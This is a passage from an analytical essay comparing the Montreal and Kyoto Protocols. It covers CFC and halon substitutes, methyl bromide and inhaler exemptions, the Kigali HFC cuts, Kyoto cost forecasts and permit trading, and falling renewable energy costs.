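Usable substitutes could have existed before 1987 even though patents increased afterward, because inventors keep patenting improvements to products that already work. Many CFC users also never needed a new refrigerant-like chemical. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based method of cleaning electronics that it said worked as well as CFC-113, the usual solvent. Work on it had presumably begun before the treaty. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15% of former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to other fluorinated chemicals. Different technologies, better containment and doing without accounted for the rest. Dugoua's 14 compounds therefore cover the part of the problem where the case that the treaty led to substitutes is strongest.

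The flat line in patents before 1987 rules out a flood of early inventions, but not early research. The rise in patents becomes statistically clear in 1989, and Dugoua cites research on energy patents that found an average lag of 3.7 years between a change in prices and the inventions it prompts. If the lag for CFC substitutes was even close to that, some of the 1989 patents came from work that began in 1986, when DuPont had already come out for a limit and American officials were preparing their negotiating position. *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*, an article in The Scientist apparently written in 1988, features a chemist at a small Florida company, Petroferm, whose work had shifted from petroleum towards a replacement solvent over the previous two years.

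Dugoua says her estimate covers the signing, the ratifications, the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992, and the American law that put them into effect. She compares all of this with a world that had only limited unilateral action. That comparison favors the treaty, because EPA was under a court order to propose a decision on CFCs and some American controls might well have come without an agreement.

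Public alarm is another possible cause, since scientists firmly tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs in March 1988. Dugoua tested this by looking separately at six substitutes with purely industrial uses that shoppers would never see, such as large chillers and precision cleaning. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these too. Consumer pressure is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, though alarm could still have worked indirectly by convincing companies that governments would act. Public money also played some part. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose incentive was the protocol's timetable, measured the physical properties of possible refrigerants and gave industry the results.

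The estimate therefore measures the effect of limits that companies either faced or expected, and the signing of the Montreal Protocol was only one reason they expected them. The earlier American ban on CFC spray cans seems to have done little to encourage research on these compounds. The number of patents on them stayed low for nearly a decade after the ban, which counts against Sunstein's suggestion that domestic rules had already pushed American producers to innovate. For refrigeration, at least, the popular story that substitutes came before the treaty is mostly wrong. In 1987, companies knew which chemicals might work, but they still had to test them for safety and learn to make them cheaply.

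### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

Much of the 50% cut in CFCs agreed in 1987 was possible without new chemicals. More than a third of world use, weighted by damage to ozone, was still in spray cans for cosmetics and similar products. Recycling was cheaper than the new compounds and quicker to introduce. Suppliers sold more than $2 billion of equipment for recovering refrigerant from cars within a year of completing its development. Eliminating CFCs was much harder, because some uses needed replacements that were still in the laboratory. Negotiators failed to agree on a full ban in 1987 but agreed on one in London three years later.

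Dugoua explains the change as a ratchet. If the first cut in pollution lowers the cost of the next, a modest agreement can lead to an ambitious one that nobody would have signed at the start. Earlier models of environmental treaties, including one by Barrett from 1994, treated the cost of cutting pollution as fixed. In those models, large agreements hold together only when states would have done nearly as much on their own.

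In the invented example of ten states, suppose that the full restraint, which costs each state 6, consists of two equal cuts. Each cut gives every state a benefit of 0.5 for each state that makes it. The easy cut costs 0.4, so a state gains from making it alone. The hard cut costs 5.6, which is more than the 5 each state would receive if all ten made it, so no sensible treaty would include it. If the easy cut prompts research that lowers the cost of the hard one to 3, a treaty requiring the hard cut would leave each state better off by 2. But a state that held out while the other nine made the cut would gain 4.5, so the treaty would still need a penalty of more than 2.5. States would make the hard cut without a penalty only if its cost fell below 0.5.

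Costs fell between 1987 and 1990, but the evidence against CFCs also became much stronger, which raised the expected benefit of a ban. The companies' interests shifted too, because a firm that has built a plant for HFC-134a wants CFCs off the market. Dugoua's patent counts show that research grew, but they can't show how much each of these changes contributed to the London agreement.

The ratchet also depends on companies believing that the first limit will hold. In 1980 EPA proposed to freeze the remaining American uses of CFCs, industry blocked the plan, and producers dropped their research on substitutes soon after. Trade restrictions backed the Montreal limit, and companies took it seriously enough to invest in substitutes they still expected to cost several times as much as CFCs.

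## Ozone-depleting chemicals that were hard to replace

The Montreal Protocol now covers nearly 100 chemicals, and some were much harder to replace than others. In *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*, Parker and Young list affordable substitutes among the reasons the treaty worked. If that was the main reason, we would expect governments to have acted more slowly on chemicals with poor substitutes. The table shows when the treaty required developed countries to stop production.

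| Chemicals | Uses that were hard to replace | End of production in developed countries | Production allowed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire suppression in aircraft and combat vehicles | 1994 | Essential uses that existing stocks could not supply |
| CFCs | Asthma inhalers | 1996 | Essential uses |
| Methyl bromide | Killing pests in soil and in traded goods | 2005 | Critical uses, quarantine and pre-shipment treatment |
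| HCFCs | Servicing older equipment | 2020 | A small amount for servicing until 2030 |
| HFCs | Some fire suppression and inhalers | None; an 85% cut by 2036 | The remaining 15% |

Halons don't fit the prediction. They had some of the worst substitutes for their most important uses, yet their production ended first.

### How halon production could stop

Halons are relatives of CFCs that contain bromine, which makes them very good at putting out fires. Halon 1301 is used to flood enclosed spaces such as engine bays, and halon 1211 is used in hand-held extinguishers. Both add little weight. Halon 1301 poses little risk to people at the concentration that puts out a fire, whereas carbon dioxide is toxic well below the concentration needed to put one out.

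Andersen and colleagues report that 90% of halon emissions came from testing and training rather than from fighting fires, and that two leaders of the treaty's halon committee organised the research needed to end both uses. Other experts found that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment, and that companies could protect their data by keeping copies elsewhere. Computer rooms therefore didn't need another gas that worked like halon.

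Aircraft and tanks did need a substitute for halon, but their owners could use existing halon in the meantime. The Montreal Protocol limits new production and imports, so owners could keep, recycle and sell what they had. After 1993, a developed country that wanted new halon had to apply for an *essential-use exemption*. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, that no acceptable alternative was feasible, and that existing stocks could not meet the need. It also had to minimise emissions.

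The last condition decided the first round of applications. The Halons Technical Options Committee (1993) compared the requests with the world's stocks, in tonnes:

| | Stock at the end of 1993 | Available for recycling in 1994 | New production requested for 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halon 1301 | 66,000 | 5,400 | Under 200 |
| Halon 1211 | 69,000 | 1,200 | About 85 |

The committee rejected every request. It also declined to draw up a list of essential uses, because it feared that exempt users would put less effort into recycling and alternatives. The armed forces of Russia, Sweden, Britain and the United States had decided to rely on stocks, and no manufacturer of civilian or military aircraft had asked for an exemption. The treaty's technical panel agreed with the committee and thought these organisations' example had helped persuade other users to do the same.

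The end of halon production did the armed forces little harm at first because they kept their fire-suppression systems. The relative loss, *R*, was also close to zero, because a rival that secretly made new halon would have gained almost nothing while everyone had plenty.

### Combat vehicles and airliners

The stocks gave armed forces time to look for replacements, and combat vehicles show why they needed it. If a weapon pierces the armour and the fuel tank, burning fuel can fill the crew compartment in a fraction of a second, and the crew may have to stay inside. The US Army simulated this by spraying and igniting fuel in a test vehicle. A replacement had to put out the fireball without burning the crew or damaging their lungs with a surge of pressure. It also had to leave breathable air for at least five minutes.

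According to the UNEP Fire Suppression Technical Options Committee's *2022 Assessment Report*, the Army chose HFC-227ea mixed with sodium bicarbonate. Sweden and Germany set a stricter limit on toxic gases and chose HFC-236fa. Both HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Brazil chose a chemical with a much smaller warming effect, but its tests didn't cover the toxic gases the chemical forms in a fire.

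It is hard to find a halon substitute that causes little warming and is also safe in a fire, because more reactive chemicals break down sooner in the atmosphere but produce more toxic gas when they burn. Armed forces buy too little of these chemicals for manufacturers to develop one specially for them. They expect to maintain some halon systems until at least 2050, although EU rules require the last military uses to end by 2040. Halon supplies were adequate in 2022, and at least one military had more halon 1301 than it needed.

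Progress has been more limited on airliners. A fire-suppression system in a cargo hold must control a fire until the plane lands, which can take almost six hours. Regulators test candidate replacements on burning cargo, flammable liquid and an exploding aerosol can, and they are adding a test with lithium-ion batteries. Several promising chemicals failed the aerosol test because they increased the pressure in the hold when the dose was too small.

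Two systems had passed the established tests by August 2025, according to *Aircraft Fire Suppression* (2025), a paper by the aerospace industry's international association, ICCAIA. A blend of carbon dioxide and a chemical called 2-BTP would add 100 to 500 kg to an aircraft, and a system using water mist and nitrogen would weigh five to six times as much as a halon system. ICCAIA estimates that using the blend across the Airbus fleet would increase emissions by the equivalent of about 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, because heavier aircraft burn more fuel. The industry has an interest in keeping halon, so its estimates deserve some caution.

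Andersen and colleagues attribute aviation's continued use of halon more to airlines and manufacturers than to chemistry. They argue that surplus halon was so plentiful that commercial aviation saw no need to change and "dragged its feet". The evidence on engines supports them. American military aircraft designed since the early 1990s have used HFC-125 to protect their engines. A military version of the Boeing 767 also uses it, while civilian airliners still use halon 1301. The industry has a better case on cargo holds, where none of the single-chemical replacements that regulators had tested by 2022 was acceptable.

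In 1991 the treaty's halon committee forecast that stocks of halon 1301 would be enough to maintain equipment for at least 40 years after production stopped, or until about 2034. The *2026 Progress Report* (2026) from the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) expects supplies to run out in 2035, give or take four years. But it expects aircraft designs now in production to need halon for at least another 50 years. The panel knows of no new fire-suppression chemical in active development, and a new one would take at least ten years to reach the market.

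Governments may therefore have to decide whether to allow new production of halon, which developed countries stopped making for fire protection in 1994. Developing countries had longer, and *The importance of continuing to carefully manage the world’s existing halon resources* dates the worldwide end of such production to 2010. Better maintenance could delay the shortage. Halon emissions didn't fall when civil aviation's flight hours fell by 60% in 2020, which suggests that most of aviation's halon losses happen on the ground.

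### Methyl bromide and inhalers

Farmers used methyl bromide, a toxic gas, to kill pests and diseases in soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It also kills insects in grain, timber and other goods. Each treatment uses up the gas, so users had no large stock in existing equipment to draw on.

In 1993 the United States proposed to end its use of methyl bromide by 2000. Congress later delayed the deadline to 2005, the date in the treaty, and even then growers could apply for critical-use exemptions. The test for these exemptions was easier to pass than the one for halons. A government had to show that no feasible alternative existed and that losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption, but it didn't have to show that society needed the crop.

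The treaty's members authorised about 9,550 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses in the United States in 2005, 37% of what the country had used in 1991. They reduced the amount to about 5,360 tonnes in 2008, 2,060 in 2011 and 235 in 2016. Developing countries had until 2015 to stop using it and could then apply for exemptions too. TEAP received the last application in 2025 and none in 2026. By its count, the world has eliminated 62,000 tonnes of controlled use over 30 years. Countries phased out these uses more slowly than they did halons, as the claim about substitutes predicts.

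The treaty has never limited methyl bromide for quarantine, which keeps particular pests from spreading between countries, or for general treatment shortly before export. Producers made 8,935 tonnes for these purposes in 2024. Quarantine accounts for about two-thirds of the use, and TEAP expects many countries to need it for a long time. But effective alternatives exist for almost all of the other 3,000 tonnes or so, including heat, cold and other gases, and many are safer for people. Exporters still use methyl bromide where they don't need it because the treaty allows it. New Zealand and China have nevertheless cut their exempt use sharply, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs.

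The treaty's members also exempted CFC inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases while companies developed replacements. A new propellant can change how much of a drug reaches the lungs, so each new inhaler needs safety tests and approval. Exemptions became harder to get as replacements arrived. According to UNEP, the treaty's medical committee declined in 2012 to recommend CFCs for some Chinese inhalers because alternatives were available. It suggested that China use CFCs already authorised for 2013 for these inhalers, to give patients time to switch.

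Many patients switched to inhalers propelled by HFCs, which now need replacing too because they warm the climate. Pressurised inhalers still deliver about 70% of prescribed inhaler doses worldwide. TEAP reports that at least ten companies are developing propellants that cause less warming, and that the first inhaler to use one, HFO-1234ze(E), has gone on sale in Britain. If the new propellants raise prices even slightly, patients in poorer countries could be unable to afford treatment.

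### Replacements that warm the climate

Replacing CFCs with HCFCs and HFCs solved much of the ozone problem and, at first, also helped the climate. A tonne of CFC-12 warms the climate as much as 10,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 1,750 for a tonne of HCFC-22. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2010 the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals was avoiding the equivalent of 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times the Kyoto Protocol's target for its first period. But demand for cooling was growing quickly, and HFCs threatened to cancel part of this gain.

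As early as 1993, the treaty's technical panel noted that criticism of HFC-134a's warming effect was making some companies hesitate to adopt it. Small German refrigerators already used hydrocarbons, which have little warming effect but can catch fire. Even after Japanese producers had cut their costs, HFC-134a's price was approaching $3.30 to $6.00 a kilogram, three to five times the 1986 price of CFCs. EPA's experts had predicted about that ratio in 1987.

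A state that considers only ozone will count an HFC that suits existing equipment as an almost perfect substitute. The net cost of restraint leaves out any new harm to other countries, so it can make a bad replacement look good. In 2007 the treaty's members agreed to phase out HCFCs faster, partly to protect the climate. In 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, they agreed to reduce HFCs as well. Scientists estimated that this could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Kigali Amendment sets these cuts from each group's baseline:

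| Countries | Freeze | Cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | None | 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

Very hot countries can also apply for exemptions for air conditioners when no suitable alternative exists. The amendment lets each country choose which uses of HFCs to cut first, so a country can start with easy ones such as foam and leave inhalers until later. Both features fit the claim that countries restrain themselves more slowly where substitutes are poor.

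Chemical companies' reasons to support the Kigali Amendment resembled DuPont's in the 1980s. Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business, and its rival Honeywell both made newer refrigerants called HFOs, and a limit on HFCs would increase demand for HFOs. President Trump signed a law in 2020 that required an 85% cut in HFCs in the United States, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022 with more than 20 Republican votes. By January 2026, 172 countries had ratified it. The Trump administration proposed in 2025 to relax some rules on HFCs in new equipment, but the 85% cut remained in the law.

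EPA estimated in 2021 that the American HFC cuts would have net benefits of about $273 billion by 2050, but they have cost some users more than expected. The UNEP Fire Suppression Technical Options Committee predicted in 2018 that the first 10% cut would have little effect on fire protection, but prices in the United States rose significantly. American quotas count each chemical by its warming effect, so a tonne of a fire-suppression HFC uses up a large share of a producer's allowance. In the EU, where the overall cuts were deeper, the supply of new HFCs for fire protection fell by more than 90% after 2015.

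Makers of insulating foam had an easier time. TEAP reports that chemical companies expanded production of HFOs and similar chemicals in anticipation of new rules, and that competition is now reducing their cost. Like many of the CFC replacements, these are induced substitutes. Some foam makers in developing countries without limits still use an older HFC because the new chemicals cost more. According to IISD, governments will meet in November 2026 to negotiate the 2027 to 2029 budget of the Multilateral Fund, which helps such countries.

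The newer chemicals may not be the last replacements. Many fall under broad definitions of PFAS, long-lasting fluorinated compounds that European regulators propose to restrict. So does 2-BTP, an ingredient in the lighter alternative to halon in cargo holds. Some small foam factories have switched to flammable hydrocarbons without adequate fire precautions. Better insulation and shading avoid these problems and can cut the energy used for heating and cooling by about 30%, but buildings will still need some refrigerant.

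### Illegal production of CFC-11

Production of CFCs for most uses should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and their colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, once a common ingredient in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. The increase was roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Emissions from old foam and refrigerators could not easily account for it, and the most likely cause was unreported new production.

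In 2019 a second team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. Annual CFC-11 emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese foam makers had already told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the permitted alternative. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

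China could afford to give up CFC-11, and the Multilateral Fund had helped pay for the change. But a foam maker who bought the illegal chemical kept the whole saving, while people around the world shared the damage to the ozone layer. The permitted alternative, HCFC-141b, was itself being phased out, which may have made the illegal chemical more tempting. A cheap substitute makes cheating less profitable, but some firms will still cheat for a small saving if they don't expect to be caught.

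### Stocks, lobbies and exemptions

Methyl bromide and the late Kigali deadlines fit the claim that countries act more slowly when substitutes are poor. Halons fit it only if existing stocks count as part of the substitute. Experts had estimated those stocks in 1991, so when governments agreed in 1992 to end production by 1994, they knew they could do so without giving up the most important uses. That timing makes the stocks a more credible explanation than one found afterwards, since a determined defender of the claim can always find something that made restraint easy.

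The dates also reflect when governments learned of each danger. The original treaty covered CFCs and halons, but scientists did not identify methyl bromide as an important threat to ozone until 1992. This late discovery explains only part of the delay. Halon production in developed countries ended about six years after the treaty was signed, while the deadline for methyl bromide came 13 years after scientists identified the threat, and exemptions continued for much longer.

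Lobbying by users may explain some of the rest. Growers wanted to keep methyl bromide, while armed forces helped end halon production, and NATO endorsed a faster phase-out in 1992. Both groups had political influence, but their positions probably depended on what they stood to lose, since the armed forces had stocks and the growers needed a new supply every season. The effect of lobbying is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the cost of restraint. Exporters still use 3,000 tonnes of methyl bromide each year despite effective alternatives, which is clearer evidence that a good substitute doesn't produce restraint without a rule or some other reason to switch.

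## The expected cost of the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol capped each industrialised country's average yearly emissions for 2008 to 2012 relative to 1990. The United States had to get 7% below its 1990 level, Japan 6% and the European Union 8%, while Australia could go 8% above and Iceland 10%. The caps covered six gases, of which carbon dioxide mattered most. According to Sunstein, about 98% of American carbon dioxide emissions came from burning fossil fuels.

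The 7% cut was smaller than Montreal's 50%, but American emissions were growing. In 1998 forecasters expected the country's carbon emissions from energy to be a third above the 1990 level by 2010, so meeting the target meant emitting about 30% less than forecast. CFCs were used in a limited range of products, whereas fossil fuels ran cars, furnaces and most power stations, and nothing on sale in the 1990s could replace fossil fuels in all these uses at a similar price.

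The partial substitutes included burning gas instead of coal in power stations, buying more efficient equipment and using less energy. Forecasters expected roughly 70% of the cuts to come from power stations. But power stations last for decades, and a deadline around 2010 would force owners to scrap some early, which raises *K*, the cost of switching. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) cites a model in which a more gradual path to the same targets made the last ton of cuts in 2010 at least ten times cheaper.

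### Three American forecasts

The lowest forecast came from the administration that had negotiated the treaty. The Clinton White House's *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* (1998) put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion a year, about 0.1% of gross domestic product (GDP). A permit to emit a ton of carbon would cost $14 to $23. That would add 4 to 6 cents to a gallon of gasoline and $70 to $110 a year to the average household's energy bill. The forecast assumed that companies could trade permits across borders and that key developing countries would join the trading, although none of them had accepted a limit on their emissions in Kyoto.

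A few months later the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, published a much wider range. Its *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity* estimated a loss of $13 billion to $397 billion in 2010, or 0.1% to 4.2% of GDP. The agency works independently, and its report was not the department's official position. The loss depended mainly on how much of the emissions cut Americans would make at home. In the mildest case, energy emissions could rise to 24% above the 1990 level, with forests, other gases or purchases from abroad making up the difference. In the most severe case, energy users would make the whole 7% cut themselves. Much of the loss in that case was a temporary shock, since the report forecast a loss of only 0.2% to 0.8% of GDP in 2020.

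Both sides of the political argument used the agency's most severe case. The Heritage Foundation's *The Department of Energy's Report on the Impact of Kyoto* claimed that the agency had effectively refuted the White House, and cited a gasoline price of $1.91 a gallon instead of $1.25. But in the agency's mildest case the loss was 0.1% of GDP, the same share as in the White House forecast. The Alliance to Save Energy's *EIA Report Steering Policy Makers Wrong* (1998) criticized the 4.2% figure for ignoring energy efficiency. This criticism isn't quite fair, because people in the agency's model did buy more efficient equipment as prices rose. But the model excluded induced substitutes, meaning new technologies that high prices might bring about, much as EPA's engineers had done when they priced the alternatives to CFCs.

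The third forecast, an industry-funded study by the firm WEFA, predicted the loss of 2.4 million jobs and $300 billion of GDP, or $2,700 a year per household. Sunstein calls these figures "wildly inflated". WEFA's selection was one-sided: it published only the expensive case, because it did not believe that a workable trading system could be ready in time. But the Energy Information Administration got similar numbers in its most severe case, which assumed that Americans would make all the cuts at home. That case had a larger loss of GDP and almost the same rise in gasoline prices (66 cents a gallon, against WEFA's 65).

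Disagreement over trading therefore explains much of the gap between the forecasts. Barrett notes that the White House's own analysis implied a cost perhaps ten times higher, or $70 billion to $120 billion a year, if countries did not make the cuts wherever they were cheapest. Montgomery, a critic of the White House quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Kyoto's costs*, predicted over $100 billion a year if governments restricted trading more than the administration assumed. The two sides roughly agreed on what Kyoto would cost without cheap permits but disagreed sharply about whether the permits would exist. The choice of model mattered too. For a 7% cut, the consultants Charles River Associates forecast a GDP loss of about $206 billion in 2010, roughly half the agency's figure.

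### How permit trading changes the cost

In an early estimate, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the cost of avoiding the last ton of carbon at $125 if rich countries met their Kyoto targets separately, and at $11 if cuts were made wherever they were cheapest. Trade between countries could produce this saving. If an American power company would have to spend $125 to avoid emitting another ton, and a Chinese company could avoid one for almost nothing, the American company could pay the Chinese one to make the cut. Total emissions would be no higher, and the two companies would have over $100 to share. They could repeat the trade until avoiding the next ton cost the same in both countries.

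Sunstein takes his main cost figures from a later book by Nordhaus and Boyer. These figures are present values, which add up the costs of many years after discounting the later ones, so they cannot be compared with the yearly figures above.

| Who can trade permits | Cost to the US, in billions of 1990 dollars |
|---|---|
| All countries | 91 |
| Industrialised countries only | 325 |
| Nobody | 852 |

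Every row has the same American target, 7% below the 1990 level, and the same coal, gas and cars. Yet the cost without trading is more than nine times the cost with global trading. Trading lowers the cost because a country that lacks a good substitute at home can pay for cuts in a country that has one. The net cost of restraint, *c*, therefore depends partly on the trading rules that negotiators choose.

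Some of the saving, however, came from cutting emissions less. Russia's ceiling was its 1990 level, and its economy had since collapsed, so it had permits to sell without making any cuts. Negotiators called these surplus permits "hot air". Barrett calculated that if the Kyoto ceilings had already applied in 2000, the United States and Russia together could have emitted 406 million tonnes more carbon dioxide with trading than without it, or about 6% more. He doubted that the treaty would have been stricter without the surplus permits, because the other rich countries would probably have demanded looser ceilings for themselves.

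The $91 billion estimate assumes global permit trading, which countries had not agreed to. A country needs a ceiling on its emissions before it can have spare permits to sell, and developing countries had refused ceilings. Kyoto instead offered them the Clean Development Mechanism, under which a rich country could earn credits by paying for a project such as a cleaner power station in India. Someone had to judge whether India would have built the cleaner station anyway, and both the buyer and the seller would gain by claiming that it wouldn't. Janet Yellen, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, guessed that the mechanism might take another 20% to 25% off the cost that remained after trading among industrialised countries. In Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates, full global trading would have taken off about 72%.

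### What the cuts were expected to achieve

Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to bring the United States about $12 billion in benefits, against the $325 billion cost. Sunstein assumes the benefits would have been roughly zero if the United States had cut emissions on its own. For the world as a whole, the expected benefits were $96 billion. Sunstein puts the world's cost at $338 billion, or $217 billion after crediting Eastern Europe with $112 billion from selling permits, though the subtraction gives $226 billion. All of these cost figures exceed the world's expected benefits.

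The benefits were small because the treaty would barely change the temperature. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100. They put the total damage from climate change at about $4 trillion, of which Kyoto would have prevented roughly 2%. The treaty would have so little effect because past emissions would keep warming the planet, the required cuts were modest, and emissions from developing countries, which had no ceilings, were growing fast. China produced 14.7% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2000, and forecasters expected its share to reach 24.5% by 2030.

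The case for leaving developing countries out was mostly about fairness. The United States had produced 29.3% of emissions between 1850 and 2002, compared with 7.6% for China and 2.2% for India, both of which were far poorer. In Berlin in 1995, the industrialised countries had agreed to act first. But in July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries in the same period. The Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which would have failed the second test because it let developing countries increase their use of CFCs for ten years.

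The exclusion raised the treaty's cost to the United States by keeping the cheapest cuts out of the permit market, and it reduced the treaty's benefit by letting emissions keep growing elsewhere.

Some economists viewed the treaty more favourably. Barrett observed in 1998 that the White House's estimate of $14 to $23 a ton roughly matched most estimates of the damage a ton of emissions does, which would have made Kyoto close to ideal for the world. But he said this held only if nearly everyone took part and made the cuts where they were cheapest, and he expected neither. The economist William Cline, whom Sunstein also cites, thought the treaty's benefits exceeded its costs for the world but not for the industrialised countries.

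### Objections to the benefit estimates

The $12 billion is the weakest number in Sunstein's comparison. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his adviser Terry Dinan criticised how the underlying model treats catastrophe. The model converts experts' guesses about the chance of losing a quarter of the world's income into an average loss, so a 2% chance of a 25% loss counts the same as a certain loss of 0.5%, although most people would pay more to avoid the first. Orszag and Dinan suggested treating emission cuts as insurance. They also pointed out that disasters in one region would affect others, so a country-by-country table of damages may be misleading. In the table they print, warming of 2.5°C costs the United States 0.45% of GDP and India 4.93%, while Russia gains.

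The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, put the total losses from climate change at 5% to 20% of world GDP. Some older estimates were 1% or 2% of GDP for rich countries and 5% or more for poor ones. Much of the disagreement is about the discount rate and how to count disasters.

For the world to break even on Kyoto, the benefit would need to be about two to four times larger than estimated, and Stern's figures could easily support an increase of that size. For the United States to break even, the benefit would need to be 27 times larger at a cost of $325 billion, or nearly eight times larger with global trading. Stern's estimates for the United States don't come close to supporting either increase. They range from a loss of 1.2% of GDP to a gain of 1% for 3°C of warming, though they don't fully count hurricanes and other extreme weather.

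The argument for the treaty as insurance against catastrophe has a similar difficulty, because preventing 0.03°C of warming gives very little protection. *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto* argues that catastrophes would have to be "exceedingly likely" for the treaty to make economic sense.

But the $12 billion estimate treats Kyoto as if nothing would follow it. Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who was a US government official for most of the 1990s, argues that Kyoto was the first of several planned steps. Developing countries wanted to see rich countries cut emissions before they accepted limits of their own. If American cuts had brought China into a later treaty, most of their value would have come from that treaty, a possibility Sunstein expressly sets aside. Nobody can reliably estimate that value, but it is still the best reason to think $12 billion was far too low. Montreal is a precedent,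 since it began with a 50% cut and grew into a phase-out.

In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Magraw goes further and calls cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto so speculative as to be meaningless. He also denies that they influenced American policy much, and instead blames that policy on a Congress hostile to regulation and on the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and dislike of international law. He reports that when one of his staff asked President Bush in 2001 why he wouldn't sign Kyoto, Bush replied that it wouldn't be cool.

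The dates support Magraw on how much the forecasts mattered, because the Senate passed its resolution before the treaty existed and before any of those described here came out. Sunstein answers that senators had a rough sense of the costs and benefits without the numbers, and the resolution does mention job losses, energy costs and the exemption for developing countries. Magraw's account of the Bush years can't explain why every Democrat who voted in 1997 supported the resolution. He is right, though, that the Senate never voted on Kyoto itself, because neither Clinton nor Bush submitted it. His best example is the Law of the Sea treaty, which suggests that a treaty can fail in the Senate even when the people who would bear its costs want it. Industry, the security establishment and both presidents supported it, but the Senate still hadn't approved it in 2008.

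### Montreal and Kyoto compared

The table puts the estimates for the two treaties side by side, in billions of dollars. The Kyoto costs assume trading among industrialised countries.

| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the US | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit to the US if all comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit to the US from acting alone | 1,373 | About 0 |
| Cost to the world | 235 | 217 or 338 |
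| Benefit to the world | 1,131 | 96 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. EPA's American figures for Montreal are in 1985 dollars, and the Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars. The world estimate for Montreal stops in 2060, while EPA counted harm to Americans born as late as 2075. EPA also used a low discount rate. But even if a higher rate cut the American benefit from Montreal to a fourteenth of EPA's estimate, as EPA's test with a 6% rate roughly implies, it would still be about 20 times as large as the benefit from Kyoto.

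On these estimates, Kyoto would have cost the United States about 15 times as much as Montreal and brought it about one three-hundredth of the benefit. If the costs were swapped, Montreal would have cost the United States $325 billion, and its benefits would still have been 11 times that, or about four times if the United States had acted alone. Kyoto would have cost $21 billion, still more than its $12 billion benefit to the United States. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why the United States gained from one treaty and would have lost from the other. For the world as a whole, the two treaties cost similar amounts, and almost all of the difference is in the benefits.

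Cost better explains which countries accepted Kyoto's targets. By 1997 Russia's emissions were already 30% below its ceiling. Germany's had fallen 10% since 1990, largely because East German industry had collapsed, and Britain's had fallen 5%. The United States faced by far the largest cost and did not ratify. But Canada and Spain did, and by 2003 their emissions were 24% and 42% above the 1990 level. The targets didn't bind until 2008 and the treaty had no trade sanctions to enforce them, so a government could ratify without paying much at first.

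The swap leaves out an indirect effect of cost. China and India refused emissions ceilings at least partly because they expected to need much more coal and oil, and rich countries accepted only modest cuts for similar reasons. With a cheap replacement for fossil fuels, negotiators might have written a treaty with deeper cuts and more members, and its benefits would have been much larger than Kyoto's. Orszag and Dinan doubt that the United States would have found even a global deal attractive on the standard damage figures. China would have wanted enough permits to cover its growth, and Americans would have had to buy some of them.

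## How solar, wind and batteries became cheaper and what they can replace

When negotiators met in Kyoto in 1997, nothing on sale could replace coal, oil and gas at a similar price. That has changed for new power stations in most countries. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), found that more than 90% of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market.

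### Prices since 2010

The electricity prices in the table are IRENA's world averages, in 2025 dollars. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is roughly what an American household uses in a month. The battery prices come from the research firm BloombergNEF. Its head of transport research, McKerracher, gives the 2010 price, and *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (Kothari, 2026) reports the latest one.

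| | 2010 | Latest | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity, per MWh | About $410 | $44 (2025) | 89% |
| Onshore wind electricity, per MWh | $114 | $33 (2025) | 71% |
| Offshore wind electricity, per MWh | About $210 | $78 (2025) | 63% |
| Lithium-ion battery pack, per kilowatt-hour stored | $1,474 | $117 (2026) | About 92% |

Solar panels have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990 (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*). By 2023 they cost about $260 per kilowatt of capacity, or roughly $100 for a 400-watt panel. TaiyangNews' *IRENA* (2025) reports that panels and inverters (which convert a panel's output for the grid) account for 55% of the fall in the price of solar electricity since 2010. Cheaper installation and paperwork account for much of the rest.

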